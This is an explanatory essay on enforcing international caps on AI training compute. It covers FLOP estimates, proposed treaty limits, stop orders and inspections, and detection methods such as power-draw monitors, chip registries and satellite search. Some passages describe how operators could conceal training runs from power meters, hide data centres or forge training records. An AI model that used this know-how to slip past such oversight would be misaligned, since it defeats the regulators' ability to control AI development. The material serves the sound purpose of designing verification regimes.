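# Enforcing limits on AI training compute without prior warning

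## Training compute and the limits proposed for it

A compute limit forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such limits in recent years, mostly as part of an international treaty, because they fear that models far more capable than today's could cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. No binding limit appears to be in force anywhere as of late 2026. A government that wanted one would have to decide how its regulator would find and stop a training run that breaks the rule, and whether to warn the developer first. Those decisions depend heavily on what the rule counts and how high the limit is.

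### What training compute is

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than 110,000 weeks of work for one A100 at top speed, and chips in real training runs run well below that speed.

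For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of data, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change.

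The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act contain a worked case, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The same formula works for much larger models. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that leading models at the start of 2025 were typically trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for that Llama model. Many newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise counting only the active parameters in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study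 for the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper.

A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the speed the chips actually reach. Another of the Commission's examples, again from PPC Land, is a run of 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This implies that each chip ran at roughly half its rated speed. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take about 570,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 H100s running for a little over three weeks.

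### Why regulators use it

The main attraction of a compute limit is that a developer can work out the total before a large run starts, because it has to settle the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer will normally know one to three weeks before the main training phase that a model will exceed a given amount of compute. This estimate is rough because they base it on limited public information and informal talks with company employees. Still, a model's capabilities cannot be measured at that stage because there is no model yet to test.

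A regulator can also check the figure afterwards. The parameter formula and the hardware count use different records. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both, since a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration. Companies that rent out computing power also hold usage records and can confirm the scale of a run without seeing the model.

Outsiders without these records estimate training compute considerably less accurately. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI infers the total from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10^24 from test scores alone would have accused the developer of using almost five times the limit, when the model was exactly at it.

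Large amounts of compute require large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and few can afford. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 114,000 H100s running continuously for three months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A rule about compute therefore gives regulators physical objects to monitor, which a rule about ideas or software would not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, stresses the further advantage that such a rule leaves most universities and small firms alone. Both advantages shrink as the compute limit gets lower.

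### Limits and reporting thresholds

Existing laws set compute thresholds above which developers take on reporting and other duties, but they do not prohibit training above those thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 places its heaviest disclosure duties on large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that notifies the authorities of a 10^27 FLOP run and fulfils these duties does not break either law by training at that scale.

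Under a compute limit, anyone making the same announcement would be admitting to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, who tabulated the figures, read four plans as containing such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has the lowest limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) has the next lowest. The two highest are in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

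The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how long the largest data center in December 2025 would need to reach each limit if the whole site were used. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the site's capacity at more than 20 such runs a month. The estimate uses 20 runs, or about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month.

| Plan | Training forbidden above | Licence, registration or monitoring above | Time to reach the limit at the largest data centre of December 2025 |
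|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | under 2 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | about 17 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10 weeks |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10 weeks |

These times assume that one run could use the whole site as efficiently as twenty separate runs would, which is optimistic, but Lee expects the largest site to more than double its capacity by the end of 2026. Despite these uncertainties, a regulator that learns of a run only after it has started would have weeks to react under the highest limits and perhaps less than a working day under the lowest.

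The table's classification of the 10^25 FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict limit is somewhat uncertain. Their text gives the figure as an example of the "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals and adds that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, which sounds closer to a reporting threshold. However, Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the classification presumably reflects what the group meant.

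Many existing models exceed at least one of the proposed limits. According to the figures that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are several times over the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, and neither was the largest model of its day. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also twice the 10^25 limit. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. By the formula, a developer training a dense model with 70 billion parameters would have to stop after 2.4 trillion tokens to stay within 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the data that Caputo reports for leading models. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose applies to new training, so people could go on using existing models.

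Of the proposed limits, only those of 10^27 FLOP are above every training run on record. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half that limit. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run twice the size of Grok 4 would follow within about five months. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so on the trend alone somebody should have passed 10^27 by now. Either growth has slowed or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell, which would make a limit harder to enforce.

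*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that the proposals generally favour lower compute thresholds than legislation does. Scher and colleagues' proposal fits this pattern, but the two plans with absolute limits at 10^27 do not. Those limits are ten times California's threshold and a hundred times the EU's, although the plans' licensing or registration duties begin at the EU's threshold.

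### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better data, model designs and training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At these rates, a tenfold reduction takes two to two and a half years. If a limit of 10^25 FLOP stayed unchanged for that long, it would then permit a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when the limit came into force.

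This is why some proposals would lower the limit over time. To keep a certain level of capability out of reach, a limit that starts at 10^25 has to fall to about 3 × 10^24 after one year and about 10^24 after two. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave the revisions to an expert panel with the power to act quickly. The panel would watch a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had.

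Progress is not always so gradual. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues quote. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step, and a panel would learn of such a step only afterward. Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must also restrict research on more efficient training, a far more intrusive measure that they say they are not happy to propose. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that lowering the limit also has a practical drawback, because smaller facilities can then break the rule and more people can run one.

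Other specialists want a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overwhelm the regulator's staff. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will exceed even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler add that a capability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself against it.

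The two camps are writing about different instruments, so they disagree less than they appear to. Erben and colleagues want a reporting threshold that picks out the ten to twenty most advanced current models, which means it has to rise as those models grow. A limit meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall over time. A legislator who turned an existing reporting threshold into a prohibition of this kind would therefore adopt a number that its supporters intend to raise when it needs to be lowered.

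### Compute as a measure of danger

Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Caputo argues that this link is weakening. Since late 2024 much of developers' progress has come from "reasoning" models, which use more computation to work out each answer and do not need a larger initial training run to improve. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main run can raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning usually takes around one per cent of the original compute. Greater size also no longer guarantees a lead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals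 such as GPT-5.

Compute limits can also miss small specialised models that are dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines. Researchers reversed its objective so that it looked for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. MegaSyn's training compute was far below any limit under discussion.

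Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but reply that it only has to serve as an initial filter. It helps identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine what the developer must do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is some paperwork and an evaluation. This is a convincing defence of reporting thresholds, but it does not apply to a compute limit, under which the amount of compute alone determines whether a run is lawful. Heim and Koessler themselves advise against using compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer must finally take. They would allow it to trigger precautionary measures, provided that regulators can later withdraw any that prove unnecessary.

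Supporters of a limit need a different argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests of dangerous capabilities find only the dangers that testers thought to look for, and that a full test requires a finished model, which is too late for a rule against creating it. They argue that compute is the one quantity that a regulator can know beforehand and that a developer cannot easily do without. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and treat this ignorance as a reason to set the limit low. To cover reasoning models, a rule can count all the computation used in training, including the later stages, though how much of it to count is disputed. A rule can also restrict the use of models, as *Keep the Future Human* does with a separate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run one.

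These replies seem adequate for the largest general-purpose models, where scarce chips and high capability still mostly go together. They do little about small specialised models, which need separate rules. They also have to rest on precaution, because the amount of compute used doesn't show whether a particular model would do harm, and a developer can exceed the limit without building anything dangerous.

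## What enforcement without warning can mean

A call to enforce a compute limit "without warning" can refer to any of five practices:

1. The regulator applies a limit that it never published.
2. The limit is public, but inspectors visit without telling the developer beforehand.
3. The regulator issues a stop order that takes effect before any hearing.
4. The regulator penalises the first breach and allows no cure period, meaning a fixed time in which the developer could correct the breach and escape the penalty.
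5. A technical lock on the chips blocks the run, with no official deciding.

Serious proposals defend unannounced inspections, immediate stop orders, penalties for a first breach and automatic locks. Almost nobody defends unpublished limits.

### Unpublished limits

The threat of punishment changes behaviour only if people know what is punished. A developer that has never heard of a limit of 10^24 FLOP will train the model it had planned, and a fine afterwards will not have prevented the training. Being able to calculate its training compute in advance does not help a developer that does not know the limit. Courts would probably also object to the fine under the doctrine of fair notice.

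The case is less clear when a published limit changes quickly. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Suppose a developer has permission for a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and has used 6 × 10^23 when the limit falls from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23. The developer is now over the limit without having done anything new. A stop order would still make sense, since the reason for lowering the limit applies to this run too. A fine for the computation already used would punish the developer for exceeding a limit that did not exist at the time.

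A related dispute in June 2026 concerned access to finished models, not training. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Export law is public, so this was not strictly a secret rule, but an unpublished compute limit would provoke the same demand for a legal basis every time a regulator applied it.

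### The practices that proposals defend

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the country where the site is located has 24 hours after the announcement to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. But a site with 24,000 H100s running at about half their rated speed could finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in the 24 hours before inspectors enter.

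*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend development of a model, effective as soon as the developer received the order. The bill had not left committee by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not limit compute, because the Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

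An order of this kind usually postpones the hearing rather than abolishing it. A comparable rule in financial regulation, *Temporary cease-and-desist orders* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission issue a temporary order without notice only if notice and a prior hearing would be impracticable or against the public interest. If the recipient promptly applies for a hearing, the hearing must normally begin within two days.

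A regime can penalise a first breach and still hold a hearing. The hearing establishes whether the developer broke the limit, whereas a cure period lets a developer that broke it escape the penalty by correcting the breach. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to clarify the situation. Once the Executive Council finds a violation, however, it may demand that the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The country has no right to avoid these measures by correcting the breach first.

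Automatic locks enforce a limit without an official having to act at the time. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that can exchange data with only a fixed number of others, which prevents anyone from connecting enough of them for a very large run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already listed physical limits on networking as a way to enforce "compute caps". Such a lock limits cluster size but does not count FLOP, so it mostly slows an over-limit run rather than preventing it.

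Four of the eight proposals include a remote kill switch, which is easy to confuse with an automatic lock. In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council may disable chips if it cannot verify that their owner is complying. A switch of this kind carries out a stop order that people decide to issue, and they could hear from the owner first.

### How the practices combine

If the limit is public, the regulator still has four choices, each with two options. That gives sixteen possible systems, and the table shows five of them.

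| System | Inspections | Stop order takes effect | After a first breach | Automatic lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise visits, time to correct | unannounced | after a hearing | cure period | no |
| Announced visits, strict penalties | announced | after a hearing | penalty | no |
| Emergency stop, time to correct | announced | before a hearing | cure period | no |
| Lock with ordinary procedure | announced | after a hearing | cure period | yes |
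| No warning at any stage | unannounced | before a hearing | penalty | yes |

A regulator might visit by surprise to see what the chips normally do, but still give the developer a month to correct any problems the inspectors find. Another might announce every visit but fine any developer whose records show a training run over the compute limit, even if the run has ended.

*The FRONTIER Act* separates the stop order from the cure period in much the same way. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would ordinarily have to give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to cure. If the risk were too imminent for that, the Secretary could issue the order first but would have to offer the chance to cure promptly afterwards. A developer could therefore have its training run stopped without warning, but it would have notice of the order before facing the bill's penalty of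 up to $10 million a day for violating it.

The choices affect one another in practice. A lock that works leaves fewer breaches to penalise, and a cure period has little value if the developer cannot correct anything. A developer cannot take back computation it has already used, so "curing" an over-limit run has to mean something such as stopping it and destroying the resulting model.

### Warnings before and after the limit

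A regulator can also warn a developer before it breaks the rule, for example by sending an alert when a training run reaches 80 per cent of the limit. The developer is still acting lawfully at that point, so the alert does not excuse any breach, and the regulator can still penalise the first one without a cure period.

The alert's usefulness depends on how fast the run is going. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 1,000 H100s would have almost five days between the alert and the limit. The largest data centre of December 2025, if one run could use all of it, would have about 20 minutes. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same data centre would have about two weeks. A regulator that wants to give developers time to react would do better to define the alert in hours or days than as a percentage.

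Scher and colleagues place their warning much earlier. Developers' governments would have to report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison require some form of approval before training. Such approval lets a developer discover a misunderstanding before it has spent anything. But approval and alerts both depend on the regulator knowing about the run, and an alert also requires a reliable running total of the compute used.

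A warning sent after training has passed the limit has a different function, because the developer has already broken the rule. The regulator can still stop further training, and perhaps keep the developer from using or copying the model. But if the regulator lets the run continue while it waits for an answer, the developer gets to use more computation.

### Three invented cases

How much a warning helps depends heavily on what the developer knows. In the cases below, the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run, as it does in *The FRONTIER Act*.

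Suppose first that a developer makes a counting mistake. It trains a dense model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It then uses another 8 × 10^22 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores on its own answers, but forgets to count this. The true total is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, four per cent over the limit.

An alert at 80 per cent would prevent this breach if the regulator included its running total and asked what training was still to come. The developer could then end the main run at 9 × 10^23 and have enough left for the reinforcement learning. A warning after the breach that pointed out the missing stage could still help. The developer could return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the limit was crossed and destroy the later versions. This would eliminate the forbidden model, although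 the computation spent on it would be lost. A cure period makes most sense in this case.

The regulator should not rely on the developer's own figure for the alert. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer that performs 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic might convert them to 6 × 10^23 and believe it is well within the limit. If the regulator used that figure, the alert would never go off. The draft treaty also makes little allowance for honest mistakes, because its definitions presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence.

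A developer might instead falsely declare a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, obtain approval, and let the run continue past both the declared total and the limit. An alert at 80 per cent of the limit would arrive exactly when the run was due to end. The developer would learn nothing new about the rule from it, but might stop on seeing that the regulator was watching. The same reading would be more useful to the regulator, because a run that continues beyond its declared total is suspicious before it reaches the limit. If the run used 1,000 H100s, the regulator would have almost five days to find out why it was continuing.

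Once a run has passed the limit, a warning would be a demand to stop by a certain date. Even a developer that obeyed could keep training until then. In five days, 1,000 H100s would add about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the limit, and 24,000 H100s would add about five times the limit. An immediate stop order would prevent this, and the regulator could hear the developer's explanation while the run was halted. Scher and colleagues' draft follows roughly this order. A government that discovers an over-limit run must halt it and may let it resume only with the technical body's approval. A stop order requires the regulator to detect the run while it is under way. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish this kind of monitoring from audits, which catch false declarations after the fact. If an audit finds a false declaration months later, the run will already have ended, and a warning could only concern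 the finished model or the developer's next run.

The last developer trains at an undeclared site, so the regulator does not know about the run and cannot send the developer an alert. Before the breach, the regulator can only give a general warning by publishing the rule and setting a deadline for declaring chips. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An operator that kept such a cluster off the register after that would have broken the rules even if its training run never reached 10^24 FLOP.

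When the regulator does find the site, a warning would be a letter to the operator or advance notice of an inspection. It might end the run, but it would also give the operator time to delete records, move chips or copy the model elsewhere. The searches of people and vehicles in Scher and colleagues' draft would make it harder to remove hardware, but they would not stop somebody from sending the model over a network. This developer would learn less from a warning than the other two, and would gain more from the delay. The regulator may also be wrong about the site, since a building with heavy power use and large cooling units could be an ordinary data centre. An unannounced inspection would settle that and do less harm to an innocent operator than an immediate stop order or a fine.

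## How a regulator can detect or block a run over the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for it is needed mainly at the start of the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, which concentrate on monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute limits get lower.

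### Monitored sites

Sending inspectors is the quickest method to introduce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start immediately with site visits, chip counts and security cameras, while most of the technical methods they review need years of research. Inspectors can also be stationed at a site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). That paper is about bans on research, but data centres could have resident inspectors too.

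Counting chips shows how much computation a site could perform, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one for users (inference), because a rack looks the same in both cases. The regulator therefore needs measurements as well. Electricity use is a good candidate because the regulator can own the meter and does not have to trust the operator's software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200, using a probe clamped to the chip's power supply. A statistical model learned the current's patterns during permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. On the test day, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of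 declared work.

These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a small model of 168 million parameters. If each of 1,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than a hundred an hour. They would probably have to respond only when many chips raised an alarm at once, as should happen during a large run.

The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. In Kimpson's tests, leaving out one kind of permitted work could set off almost constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. But a corrupted recording could make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble. Testing the monitor on known training work exposes some of these faults but not all, so the regulator would have to supervise the original recording closely.

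A single meter for the whole site would be easier to install. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange their results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this pattern. In simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96 per cent or more of unconcealed runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in one per cent of the samples without such a run.

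Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight attempts at concealment. The most successful hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguised run needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If that holds at larger scales, a developer that hides a run has to train for longer or use more chips, and either gives the regulator a better chance of noticing.

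In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and warned that power data alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The two later papers give false-alarm rates, but one set comes from a single chip and the other from a simulated data centre. Kimpson and colleagues accept that other computing work with a similar rhythm would set off their meter. Such an alarm could reasonably justify an inspection, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

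Neither method counts FLOP. If the operator has declared only inference, any training is suspicious. If the operator may train up to the limit, the regulator also needs a running total of the FLOP used in training.

The regulator can avoid part of this problem at sites that only need to run finished models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can easily carry text for users, but training across many groups would require exchanging far more data and would become very inefficient. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not have to see the operator's code.

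### Checking a declared run

The running total can come from what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator lists what its chips have done, the regulator verifies as much of the list as it can, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a run over the limit.

A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 570,000 of them, so the operator would have to account for more than 93 per cent of the year's chip-hours to show that no such run took place. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the operator would not have to account for any, because the site could not reach the limit in a year.

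An operator could of course submit a false list. The proposal to check it by repeating parts of the declared run goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which adapted a technique for proving who had trained a model. The check has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
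2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. An inspector selects chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the transcripts that explain them.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next. Small hardware variations prevent an exact match, so the inspector allows a slight difference.
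5. If the samples match, the inspector uses the transcript to work out how much compute the run took.

Repeating a few segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, and the developer's data can stay on the trusted computer. But Shavit had no proven way to rule out a forged transcript and left this as an open problem. Still, the developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the inspectors will apply, so even imperfect tests make forgery risky.

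Shavit also worked out how many chips the inspectors must examine. In slightly simplified notation, the number per round of inspections is at least

[ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (interval between rounds / length of the run)

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in it and saved a copy that proves this. The logarithms appear because the chance that none of n randomly chosen chips provides this proof is (1 − q)^n.

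An owner of 100,000 H100s who spreads a run of 10^24 FLOP over a year needs only about 32 of the chips, running at full rated speed. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 32 will hold evidence after 30 days, so the share of the owner's chips that hold evidence (q) is about 0.0003. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run during the year, inspectors must examine around 7,600 chips, or 630 a month. A limit of 10^25 FLOP reduces this to about 760 a year, and a limit of 10^27 to six or seven.

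These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because only copies saved after the run has passed the limit are incriminating. Catching a smaller excess takes more inspections.

Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among them would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same calculation, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take more than 2,000. The scheme has gaps because many older chips lack the security features it needs. Shavit would also exempt some chips used for other scientific work until inspectors can reliably distinguish that work from training.

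### New chips

Random inspections work only if the regulator knows which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit therefore proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory onward. Whoever holds the chips at each stage of production would be responsible for any that go missing, and the directory would link each finished chip's identification number to its owner. Owners would have to report sales and damaged chips. Inspectors would compare the numbers on an owner's chips with the directory, and this would also reveal whether the owner had secretly sold any.

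*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering chip factories and data centres as well. Chips could also help prove their location. A chip answers signals from several servers at known locations, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. This normally identifies the country but not the building, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

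Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task manageable because TSMC and ASML are dominant and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use. Governments would by default refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime, and would halt production at any factory they could not track. In the worst case, they could halt all AI chip production. Secret factories for advanced chips are not feasible today, but secret factories would be easier to build if simpler chips were enough to break the limit.

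Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because training spread over several sites is harder to detect at each one. Although a chip registry cannot show that a run is over the limit, a regulator can use it to discover that chips are missing before anyone has trained a model on them, which is earlier than any meter could detect a problem.

### Hidden chips

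A registry that starts now will miss some of the chips already sold. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

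A regulator may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. An intelligence agency could presumably find more. Still, a regulator enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to worry about as few as 1,000 H100s, one thousandth of the missing million.

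Satellite images are the main way to look for sites without anyone's cooperation. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and needs large cooling equipment, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings of that size. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3 per cent of smaller buildings do. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

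Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The table shows their assessment and how long each facility would take to reach three of the proposed limits with its chips running at half their rated speed.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Detection without concealment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
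|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | likely | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | mostly possible | 2.4 days | 24 days | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 | difficult | 24 days | 8 months | 65 years |
| 100 | no distinctive outward sign | 8 months | 6.5 years | 650 years |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce against hidden sites than a limit of 10^24, because a facility small enough to escape notice would take so long to exceed 10^27 that its chips would be obsolete first. Even a facility the size of a shipping container could exceed 10^24. This is a serious practical objection to 10^24, the lowest proposed limit, whatever its merits as a precaution.

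The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it rests on a single open study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. The program therefore has difficulty with small sites, but a better-equipped searcher might find them. Concealment, on the other hand, could keep larger sites from being found. Koopmanschap and Barten think a regulator could not fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the latter would be difficult.

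Electricity records can narrow the search if utilities cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and many other businesses use that much power around the clock. Even at 10 MW, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand. The regulator can learn more by comparing the records with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may have unusual power use.

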